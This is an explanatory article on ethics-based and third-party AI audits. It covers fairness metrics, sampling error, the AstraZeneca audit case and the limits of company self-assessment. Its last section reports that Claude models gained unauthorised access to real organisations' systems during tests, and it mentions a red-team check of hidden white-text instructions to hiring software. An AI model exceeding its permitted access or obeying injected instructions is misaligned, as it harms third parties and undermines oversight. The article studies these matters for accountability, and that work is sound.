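# Independent ethics-based audits of AI systems: data access, privacy, continuous checking and the limits of company self-assessment

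## What an ethics-based audit is

An ethics-based audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, behaves consistently with stated ethical principles or norms. Accounting firms, start-ups, universities, journalists and companies' own staff have carried out checks under this or a similar name, on products from recruitment software to face recognition. The word "audit" and the basic idea come from accounting, where someone who does not run the business examines the evidence and gives an opinion that other people can rely on.

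### The parts of an audit

Suppose a firm sells software that scores job applicants' CVs, and the employers who buy it interview the top scorers. An outside body wants to check whether the software treats men and women alike. That body is the auditor, and the firm is the auditee.

The subject of an audit may be the software alone, or it may include how the vendor picks training data, tests new versions and decides on releases. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, calls an audit of a system's outputs narrow and an audit of the provider's processes broad. A narrow audit is good at showing that a system gives women lower scores, but finding the cause, such as an unbalanced set of training CVs or tests that nobody ran, usually requires a broad one.

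An audit also needs criteria, which are the norms, metrics and thresholds against which the auditor judges the evidence. "Treats men and women alike" is too vague to be a criterion, because it can be measured in several ways that may give conflicting results. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checks of this kind, puts the requirements first so that the auditor knows what information to collect. Setting the criteria first also makes it harder to choose a metric for the result it gives. Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), quotes a warning from the researcher Bandy that auditors can almost always find some metric that suggests discrimination. A vendor who can choose the metric after seeing the evidence can presumably find a flattering one just as easily.

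The evidence for the hiring tool might include scores for test CVs, source code, training data, interviews with engineers and records of whom employers actually hired. The auditor draws a conclusion from this evidence about how far the tool meets the criteria. The last part is the intended reader. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool, a regulator, a rejected applicant and the vendor's board need different information from the audit and different degrees of confidence in it.

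### The definition and the case for it

Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, describe a structured process in which someone assesses an entity's behaviour "for consistency with relevant principles or norms". They use "ethics-based" rather than "ethical" because the word describes the criteria, not the auditor's conduct. They focus on what an organisation ought to do "over and above the existing regulation". If the hiring vendor has promised that a person will read every application before the software's score can rule it out, an ethics-based auditor can check whether this happens, even if no law requires it.

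Mökander and Floridi leave open whose principles count. They want audits to make visible whichever values a system already embodies, rather than have auditors write a code of ethics. A vendor that adopts undemanding principles can therefore pass easily. Mökander and Floridi also accept that choosing among incompatible definitions of fairness remains "a fundamentally political question", which no auditor can settle by measurement.

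Their case for the practice starts from a gap. By 2021 many institutions had published principles for trustworthy AI, but adoption was voluntary, and companies had neither the tools nor much incentive to turn principles into criteria that anyone could verify. Mökander and Floridi list six ways in which audits could help, and all six carry over to the hiring tool:

- Managers get a running picture of the tool's outcomes on which to base decisions.
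- Rejected applicants can learn why the tool scored them low, and how to contest it.
- Auditors can apply norms that suit recruitment in particular.
- Someone may notice a harm before thousands of applicants suffer it.
- Responsibility for the tool attaches to people within existing structures.
- An authorised outsider can inspect trade secrets and personal data that the vendor could not publish.

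These were arguments rather than empirical findings. Mökander and Floridi also listed sixteen constraints on such audits, including tests that do not predict behaviour in real use, auditors who lack the access they need, and a general lack of clarity about who audits whom. Two years later, Mökander wrote in a doctoral thesis that the central claims still lacked sufficient empirical support. The thesis added some evidence from 12 months of observing the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit with an external auditor. Mökander concluded that such audits have significant limitations but can, if well designed, help an organisation identify and reduce some ethical risks. AstraZeneca funded the doctorate, as the thesis discloses. A single case at a willing company is decent evidence that an audit of this kind is workable, but weak evidence about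 companies that would rather not have one.

### Neighbouring kinds of check

People often use "audit", "impact assessment", "red teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, as Bogen points out in *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights organisation. The differences matter to anyone deciding how much to rely on a result.

A **legal compliance audit** takes its criteria from law. The same test can serve both a legal and an ethics-based audit. For example, a comparison of interview rates for men and women is evidence about compliance with discrimination law and with the vendor's own fairness policy. The two audits differ when conduct is not clearly illegal. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, collected billions of images from social media without users' consent. Mökander notes that it remains unclear whether the company broke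 the law, although it evidently violated what customers and citizens expected of it. An auditor checking only legal compliance might have had little to report, whereas one applying a principle of consent would have found a clear violation. Ethics-based audits cover more conduct, but their results are harder to compare. RTAU (2021), a UK government blog on AI assurance, named the lack of commonly accepted standards as a main barrier even to compliance checks, and described checks on risk as more customised and dependent on context. Two ethics-based audits of rival hiring tools may therefore not measure the same thing.

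A **capability evaluation** measures what a system can do, for example how accurately it extracts a work history from a CV. The measurement becomes part of an audit when someone judges it against a criterion and takes responsibility for the conclusion. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru is a borderline case. It showed that commercial systems for classifying people's gender from photographs were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Researchers routinely call the study an audit, but it set no pass mark, and it is closer to what ISO/IEC calls testing, which means determining a system's characteristics by a set procedure.

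**Red teaming** means attacking a system to make it misbehave. Bogen distinguishes two aims. The first is to find unforeseen harms, which calls for a broad group of testers who are free to choose what they try. This is not auditing, because they work without criteria. The second is to test a particular safeguard, which may need specialist knowledge, exact definitions and a protocol. Suppose the hiring vendor claims that applicants cannot raise their scores by hiding instructions to the software in white text. A team that tries this under a fixed protocol and counts its successes is producing audit evidence.

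An **impact assessment** usually estimates a system's future effects. The fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU AI Act, for instance, compares the harms that a high-risk system is likely to cause with the rights in the EU's Charter. An assessment after launch is harder to distinguish from an audit. A research summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes a risk assessment before a system's release from an "impact evaluation" of its effects afterwards, which closely resembles what other writers call an impact audit. Both might involve counting the women whom the hiring tool turned away, but only an auditor has to go beyond describing the effects and say whether they are consistent with the criteria.

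**Certification.** An audit is a process that may or may not lead to a certificate. ISO/IEC reserves the word "certification" for a third party's statement that someone has demonstrated conformity with the requirements, and calls a company's own statement of conformity a "declaration". Vendors have an interest in blurring the distinction between an audit and a certificate. HireVue, which sells candidate screening, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, whose auditors reviewed documents and interviewed stakeholders inside and outside the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, reports that critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. A vendor that advertises an audit report as showing no problems, when few people can read it, gets the commercial benefit of a certificate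 without having been certified.

### First, second and third parties

Who performs the check matters as much as what kind of check it is, but the terms for it are even less consistent, with two conventions in use. ISO/IEC classifies checks by interest and control. A first party provides the product or is itself the object of the check, a second party has a user's interest in the product, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. *Who Audits the Auditors?* follows a convention from AI research based on contracts, in which internal teams are first parties, contractors are second parties, and only bodies with no contractual tie to the auditee are third parties. The two conventions give different labels in most cases when applied to the hiring tool.

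| Who checks the hiring tool | ISO/IEC | *Who Audits the Auditors?* |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own staff | First party | First party |
| A consultant whom the vendor pays and controls | First party | Second party |
| An audit firm that the vendor pays but does not control | Third party | Second party |
| An employer thinking of buying the tool | Second party | No clear place |
| A consumer group or regulator acting for the public | Second party | Third party |
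| A journalist with no ties to the vendor | Third party | Third party |

Christo Wilson, Alan Mislove and co-authors published an audit of pymetrics, another candidate-screening company, after examining its code and testing the code on deliberately biased data. The company marketed this as a "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The label was wrong under the research convention, but whether it was wrong under the ISO/IEC convention depends on how much control pymetrics had, which is hard for an outsider to tell.

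The most useful definition of a third-party AI audit is one whose auditor neither built the system nor buys or deploys it. Whether the company pays or controls the auditor is a separate question about the auditor's independence. If the definition also ruled out payment and control, it would exclude almost every audit that includes confidential material, since access to that material normally comes with a contract.

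Company self-assessment is a first-party check under either convention, but it covers quite different practices. In the plainest case, a product team fills in a checklist about its own hiring tool. An internal audit department is more distant from the product, and Mökander and Floridi accept it as an auditor provided that it works independently of day-to-day management. Large companies already divide financial control among managers, internal auditors and external auditors, an arrangement known as the "three lines of defence".

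Bogen places self-assessment at the low end of a scale of independence but still sees value in it, because insiders have privileged access, can act on problems early, and leave a paper trail that outsiders can examine later. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case made headlines in 2018, and it is unusual mainly because the public heard about it. In the current US debate, the argument for outside assessment rests on what insiders lack. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cites fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise, but warns that reliable evaluations are notoriously hard to build, whoever runs them.

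### From company accounts to frontier models

The modern financial audit dates from 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to give investors audited statements. Shareholders could not watch the managers of large companies, so they needed someone to do it for them. The accounting scholar Michael Power later called the practice a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort.

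AI auditing also grew out of "audit studies", field experiments that social scientists have run since the 1950s to expose discrimination by varying one characteristic and holding the rest steady. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported on an experiment in which they answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with Black-sounding names. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing algorithms, and outsiders were soon doing so without permission. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that purported to predict reoffending, and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. None of these tests was commissioned to reassure anyone, and much of the later disagreement over what counts as an "audit"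 arises because AI auditing has both origins.

Around 2020 the idea moved inside companies, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published a framework for internal audits that run alongside development. Each stage produces documents, and the auditors judge decisions against the organisation's own values. In April 2020, Miles Brundage and a large group from universities and companies, including Google and Intel, suggested that third-party auditors verify developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. Practice lagged behind these proposals. Only 56 of the 152 people who answered the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* had ever taken part in an audit of an AI system, and Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told its interviewers that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

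In January 2026, Brundage returned to the subject with a different group and a narrower scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as a rigorous check by a third party, who gets secure, in-depth access to non-public information. The auditor verifies what a frontier developer claims about safety and security, and judges whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Several co-authors work for organisations that already assess such systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so the proposal comes partly from people who would do the auditing.

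The method is much the same, with an auditor, an auditee, norms, evidence, and a conclusion for outsiders. The norms overlap only partly with the older ethics agenda. Brundage and colleagues name four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. Biased outputs are included under unintended behaviour, but only if they are serious enough to risk large-scale harm. Privacy is covered mainly as the protection of user data from theft or misuse. The fairness claims of the 2020 proposal have no heading of their own. Neither do consent to the use of data, labour practices or energy use, all of which *Who Audits the Auditors?* had listed as things an AI audit might examine.

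The two kinds of audit also cover different parts of the supply chain. If the hiring vendor builds its tool on a frontier model, a frontier audit covers the model's developer and not the vendor. Its auditors could find the developer's safeguards against cyberattacks and theft sound without learning anything about how the tool ranks women's CVs. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company, such as the vendor, is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

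## Turning an ethical principle into a test

Before an auditor can check whether hiring software is fair, somebody has to decide what fairness requires of it (the norm), how to measure that (the metric) and how bad a result must be to count against the vendor (the threshold). The auditor then compares the evidence with the threshold and reports a finding. Choosing a different norm, metric or threshold can change that finding.

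### From "fair" to 0.73

For the firm whose software scores CVs, the norm might be that men and women who apply should have the same chance of an interview. The obvious metric is the selection rate, the share of applicants in each group whom the software picks. In the auditor's data, it picks 60 of 200 men (30%) and 33 of 150 women (22%). The lower rate divided by the higher, which auditors call the impact ratio, is 0.73.

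Other metrics would also fit the principle. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) lists the ratio alongside the difference between the two rates, here 8 percentage points, and the "equal opportunity difference", which compares selection rates among suitable applicants only. The choice between ratio and difference matters most when few people are selected. If the software picked 3% of men and 2% of women, the ratio of 0.67 would look alarming, but the difference would be only one percentage point.

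The best-known threshold comes from US employment guidelines of 1978. Under their "four-fifths rule", the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.73 is below that threshold, but it would have been exactly 0.80 if the tool had picked three more women.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how computer scientists changed this rule when they made it a standard metric in fairness software. The guidelines compare each group with the group that does best, whereas the metric compares a minority with the majority, as if the majority always did best. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. The hiring tool rejects 78% of women and 70% of men, a ratio of 1.11, which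 looks much less serious than the ratio of 0.73 between selection rates for the same decisions.

### What chance does to the verdict

The applicants in an audit are a sample of the people the software will score, so part of the gap may be due to chance. A common check is the two-sample z-test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone typically produces. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of the shared selection rate would be 93 of 350, or 26.6%, and the standard error of the gap would be 4.8 percentage points. The observed gap of 8 points is 1.68 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio is roughly 0.51 to 1.06, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage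 for women to none.

Under the guidelines' exceptions, a gap that breaks the four-fifths rule may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of the screening company pymetrics, counts adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The hiring tool in the example has a ratio of 0.73 but passes this test because its z is below 1.96. If every number in the example were doubled, the ratio would stay the same but z would rise to 2.37, and the tool would fail. A vendor with few applicants can therefore pass with software that would fail at a larger firm. The study also tests each job position separately, because one vendor's recommendations influence hiring for many positions at many employers,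 and a single total could hide a job in which women do badly if they do well in another.

Errors in both directions are common at this sample size. If the software selected men and women at the same rate of 26.6%, about one audit in nine would still find that women were selected at less than four-fifths of the men's rate. If the true rates were 30% for men and 22% for women, nearly a third of audits would find a ratio of 0.80 or higher. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* also concludes that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags fair practices.

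A statistically non-significant result is therefore poor evidence of equal treatment. An auditor who wants to report equality needs an equivalence test, which means setting in advance the largest gap that would not matter and checking whether the data rule out a larger one. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of bias in language models' decisions, used this test on a task in which models rank job candidates. The margin was 0.067 of a position in the ranking, and the data ruled out a racial penalty larger than 0.052. This required 12,000 additional candidate slots, which the researchers disclose they commissioned after seeing their first estimate. In an earlier version, they had fitted different statistical models to different samples, and one sample produced an interval five times wider than the original sample's despite having four times as much data.

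None of these calculations settles whether an employer has broken the law. In legal terms, a practice that unintentionally disadvantages a protected group has a disparate impact. Watkins and colleagues stress that a four-fifths ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove disparate impact in court. Judges give more weight to significance tests, the parties argue over which population to compare, and an employer can defend a gap by showing a business need.

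The rule's official standing is also weakening. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC projected in its agenda a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective in January 2027. An ethics-based auditor may still use 0.8, since the criteria need not come from law, but will need a better reason than regulators' use of it.

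### When fairness criteria conflict

Better data would reduce the sampling error but would not settle which norm to apply. Suppose the software scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and half of Group A but only a fifth of Group B are suitable for the job. In each group, 80% of the applicants it selects are suitable, and it misses 20% of the suitable applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
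|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unsuitable applicant from Group A is four times as likely to get an interview (a false positive) as one from Group B. The impact ratio is 0.40, half of what the four-fifths rule requires. The vendor can still truthfully advertise equal precision and equal miss rates for the two groups.

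The false-positive rates follow from the other figures. Write *p* for the base rate, the share of a group that is suitable, PPV for precision and FNR for the miss rate. The software correctly selects a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is one for every four when precision is 80%. Dividing the wrong selections by the unsuitable share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the false-positive rate:

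FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for Group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to show that when base rates differ, a score with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal false-positive and miss rates, unless its positive predictions are never wrong. The vendor could lower Group A's false-positive rate to 5%, but if precision stayed at 80%, the software would have to miss 80% of Group A's suitable applicants. If the miss rate stayed at 20%, precision for Group A would have to rise to 94%, compared with 80% for Group B.

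Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica had criticised. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were right because they concerned different measures. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the score had been equally precise for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference alone would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because the score also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

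The gap is arithmetically unavoidable, but it can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives every high-risk defendant the longer of two sentences. If the longer sentence adds 12 months and the groups' false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points, people who would never have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more in the group with the higher rate than in the other. The same label would not cause this harm if it led to an offer of support. An auditor therefore has to know how people use a score before deciding which error matters most.

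Because of the identity, an auditor also cannot conclude from unequal false-positive rates that someone built the system carelessly, or from equal precision that it treats people fairly. The auditor should explain the choice of criterion and report how the system performs on the main alternatives. The auditor should also check the base rates. If "suitable" means that past managers gave good ratings, and those managers underrated Group B, then their underrating accounts for part of the difference between 50% and 20%.

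### Functionality, code and impact audits

Mökander distinguishes three approaches to auditing a system, which auditors can combine. A functionality audit examines the rationale for a system's decisions. For the hiring tool, the auditor would ask whether the vendor meant it to predict job performance or resemblance to previous hires, since a tool that predicts resemblance will repeat the employer's old habits even if it works perfectly. A code audit reviews the source code, and might show that the tool deducts points for gaps in employment and so penalises people who took parental leave. An impact audit, which would include the calculations above, examines the type, severity and prevalence of the system's effects on people.

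This scheme fits language models badly. Reading a neural network's code does not show how it makes decisions, so *Auditing large language models* (2023) replaces the code audit with a model audit, which covers the model's design, training data and benchmark performance. A general-purpose model also has no single purpose for a functionality audit to examine, and its developer cannot observe its effects in products that other companies have not yet built. The paper therefore proposes external audits at three layers.

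**Governance audits** cover the developer as an organisation. The auditors review its risk management, document how it built the model, and map who is responsible for what. They need access to staff, facilities, internal documents and training data. The full report goes to the developer's management and usually stays confidential, though regulators and downstream companies may receive parts of it.

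**Model audits** take place after initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a product. The proposal suggests testing at least four characteristics: performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security and truthfulness. Information security here means how hard it is to extract training data from the model, which may include names and social security numbers. For truthfulness, the proposal cites TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 domains, but notes that a good score does not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field.

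**Application audits** cover products built on the model. They check whether the intended use is legal and ethically acceptable, then track the product's effects over time. If the hiring vendor switched to a language model, the impact ratio would belong in the application audit, because it depends on the vendor's instructions to the model and cut-off score, and on who applies.

The paper argues that audits should cover more than the application layer, even though harm happens in applications, because some problems, such as the sourcing of training data, are best dealt with upstream, and developers remain responsible for foreseeable risks in the stages they control. That seems right, but upstream results are still no substitute for downstream ones. The paper concedes that governance audits have only an indirect effect on most of the social and ethical risks it considers, including discrimination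 and misinformation. It also recommends that auditors work with developers to improve models, which makes it harder for the auditors to judge the result independently.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to test for even after an auditor has picked the right layer. None of the four model characteristics captures it, and it varies with the user as well as the product. Hours of use are easy to count, but a housebound person may use a companion chatbot heavily and be better off for it. Distress when the service is down is closer to what people mean by dependence, but measuring it would require asking users. Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out the product, so the auditor would need a comparison group to show that the chatbot caused the dependence. Dependence has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule, so somebody would have to decide how much is too much.

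### The audit at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca, whose audit Mökander observed, tried to make a full set of principles auditable. In November 2020 it committed to using data and AI in ways that are private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric. A compliance document then broke these principles into more concrete statements. Under "fair", staff were to use "robust, inclusive datasets" and to treat people "fairly and equitably", though the second requirement mostly repeats the principle.

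*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes the 12-month study. The researchers sat in on internal meetings and on meetings with the external auditor, read working documents, and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once. The 14-week audit in late 2021 combined a review of company-wide governance with closer reviews of selected projects, based on interviews and sample documents. The auditor examined no source code, datasets or model outputs in detail, which surprised some employees, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

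Most of the difficulties would be familiar to anyone who has worked in a large company:

- **Scope.** Audit staff wanted a broad definition of AI so that no risk went unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared extra red tape for established methods. The company settled on examples. A routine statistical test was out of scope, but an automated one that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial was in.
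- **Choice of projects.** There was no complete inventory of AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to identify projects for closer review.
- **Decentralisation.** Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, and commercial staff of financial and contractual ones.
- **Awareness.** Agreeing on the principles took over six months and embedding them another year, and parts of the company still did not know of the compliance document when the audit began.
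- **Suppliers.** Asked about the training data for one system, an employee answered: "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data."

The audit took about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person, even though it was fairly light and included no technical tests. Around four full-time staff had also worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up ways to show that the teams followed them. Mökander and Floridi found the discussions most fruitful when the auditors and in-house experts debated what would count as evidence that a system was fair. Ideally, that debate would happen before the audit begins.

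The study is good evidence about what such an audit costs and where it runs into difficulty. It cannot show that AstraZeneca's systems became fairer, because the researchers set out to describe the process and did not measure its effects on them. A companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), extends the observation period to two years, but some of its co-authors are AstraZeneca employees who helped to shape the governance programme they describe.

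### Vague principles and ethics washing

Sceptics can draw on the AstraZeneca case to object that ethical principles are too vague to audit. Mökander accepts much of this, noting that principles tend to be read too rigidly or too loosely to guide anyone, and that their vagueness lets companies pick whichever ones justify what they already do. The reply is that an audit needs only a baseline set in advance, not a universal definition of fairness. *Auditing large language models* adds that audits can make hidden trade-offs explicit, and so easier to defend or attack in public.

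The hiring example partly supports the reply. "Fair" became a number, and anyone who disagrees with the norm or the threshold can say exactly what they dispute. But this worked only because someone had fully defined "fair". An auditor whose criterion is still "we treat people fairly" is giving an opinion about the company's conduct, and two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

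The other objection is that ethics audits make bad systems look ethical. Critics usually call this "ethics washing"; Mökander's term is "bluewashing", making unsubstantiated claims to appear more ethical than one is. Defenders answer that an audit, unlike a published code of conduct, requires a company to demonstrate that it meets its baseline. Yet Mökander warns in the thesis that a claim to have passed an audit is hard to verify without a shared understanding of what these audits involve, and may create a false sense of security. The 2021 article adds that audits do good only when combined with justifiable values and "sincere intentions", and a company engaged in ethics washing lacks those intentions.

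This objection is the stronger of the two. AstraZeneca's audit was for internal decision-makers, and a confidentiality agreement kept the auditor's name out of the study. Nothing in the study suggests that the company misused the result, but a patient who heard that AstraZeneca had undergone an ethics-based AI audit would probably assume that someone had tested the AI. Publishing the scope, criteria and main findings would prevent that misunderstanding, but a company that wants an audit only for its reputation has a strong reason to refuse. HireVue's critics complained of this kind of secrecy.

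### Who should choose the norms

Mökander would let organisations write their own principles, if they are coherent and justifiable, or adopt public ones such as the OECD's. In the two-group example, a vendor left to choose would naturally pick equal precision. Letting the auditor choose removes that temptation, but auditors have no special authority to decide what is ultimately a political question.

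Public bodies have a better claim to that authority. Mökander has asked policymakers for guidance on resolving conflicts between norms and for an independent body to oversee ethics-based audits. But official norms can change with the government, as happened with the four-fifths rule. Consulting the people affected is difficult because applicants in Group A and Group B may want different criteria.

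For a decision as consequential as hiring, the company should at least not have the final say on how fairness is tested. It could propose a norm, metric and threshold before the auditor collects any evidence, and publish its reasons. A regulator, or organisations that represent applicants, could then object and add their own criteria. The disagreement about fairness would remain, but the company could no longer settle it alone after seeing the results.

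## Why a company's own assessment may understate risk

A vendor that no longer has the final say over the fairness test can still influence the result if it carries out the assessment itself, because it decides which versions of the software to examine, which method to use and which results to publish. Critics of self-assessment argue that these choices make companies' published estimates of risk too low on average. The best-documented test of that argument involves Anthropic, a frontier developer that let outsiders compare what it published with what it knew.

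### Incentive, choice and the missing check

A company may understate risk because it gains from a low estimate. The hiring vendor can sell its software if it finds it fair, but otherwise faces delay, retraining and perhaps a lawsuit. A frontier developer that reports a high risk may have to hold back a model under its own safety policy while competitors release theirs. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists would suffer like anyone else if people lost control of AI, but stand to gain far less than company employees from going faster. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, and so has a professional interest in outside evaluation.

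The incentive matters because an assessment leaves room for choice at every stage. The vendor might test only CVs in English, report the gap in percentage points because the ratio looks worse, or set the threshold at 0.7. Large online platforms have similar latitude when they assess their own risks under EU law. Frontier developers write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The updated thresholds may well be better, but Anthropic chose them and is also the company that has to stay below them.

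A company's assessment can mislead outsiders in these ways because they cannot repeat it. The vendor holds the code and the applicants' data, and a frontier developer holds the training records and the unreleased models. If employers could rerun the vendor's tests, they would find the ratio and discount the vendor's claims next time. Outsiders often cannot even say what would count as an error. Cotra considers companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, two people can agree that a risk is "low" with very different probabilities in mind.

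This argument depends on three conditions. Without an incentive to understate risk, companies would overestimate it as well as underestimate it. If they had no choice in how to assess risk, the incentive could not affect their estimates. If there were a good outside check, readers could correct the estimates. Even if all three conditions hold, we can conclude only that companies tend to understate risk, not that a particular estimate is too low.

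### What selection alone does to an estimate

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations about medication. Its developer makes five independent, unbiased estimates of this rate, each with a standard error of one percentage point. The average of the five would be accurate, with a standard error of only 0.45 points. But if the developer publishes only the lowest estimate, the published figure will average about 3.8%, because the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

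The effect grows with the number of estimates the developer can choose from. If the developer has promised to keep the rate below 4%, choosing which estimate to report also greatly improves its chance of appearing to have kept the promise.

| Estimates made | Average of the lowest | Chance that the lowest is below 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 29% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 58% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 82% |
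| 20 | 3.1% | 97% |

Had the developer published the average of its five estimates, that average would have been below 4% only about 1% of the time.

Readers can add back the 1.16 points only if they know that there were five estimates, which one figure and one standard error don't reveal. The bias is smaller if the estimates share data, because their errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the lowest estimate averages 4.2%. In practice, a company may run a single analysis, choosing at several points between options that all look reasonable, and never write down five complete estimates.

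### Deliberate understatement and honest bias

A developer that knows about the four higher figures and hides them is deceiving its readers, but a team can reach nearly the same result in good faith. For example, it gets 6.2%, suspects a bug, finds one, fixes it, gets 3.9% and stops looking. Every correction is right, but the team checks only unwelcome results, so errors that make the product look better remain.

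Outsiders see the same low risk estimate whether a company is deliberately misleading them or honestly mistaken, but the remedies differ. Penalties can deter deliberate deception but do little to reduce honest mistakes. For those, it helps more to set the method in advance, report every run and ask someone with no stake in the product to look for errors.

Anthropic's February 2026 report contains an error that looks like unintentional bias. The company argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It did not accuse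 anyone of bad faith. A sceptical reader is more likely to notice a miscounted answer than someone already satisfied with the conclusion.

A more serious error in the February report came from something Anthropic did not know. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August report that the filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, and it downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Ignorance is enough to explain the error without any intent to deceive, but the incentive still matters because a company that expects good news has less reason to check whether its filters are on.

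### What insiders do better

The same disclosure also counts in favour of self-assessment, since Anthropic found and published the problem itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the company revealed alarming information "that it did not have to disclose". Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but was moderately reassured by this one, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

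Insiders can also search on a scale that few outsiders could match. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts in which staff found a fourth incident, then about seven months old. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other incident as serious.

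Anthropic had the data and the means to search it, but outside pressure prompted both the first search and the second look. The company had begun its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and staff came across the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR.

A company can also make more use of what it learns about a model than an outside auditor can, because it can change how the model is trained and the auditor can only recommend changes. Cotra notes that after a run of incidents in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, to improve safety.

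Liability gives companies a further reason to be accurate, because customers, victims and shareholders can sue over a misleading assurance. But if something later goes wrong, plaintiffs can also use a written finding of high risk as evidence, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody investigates too closely.

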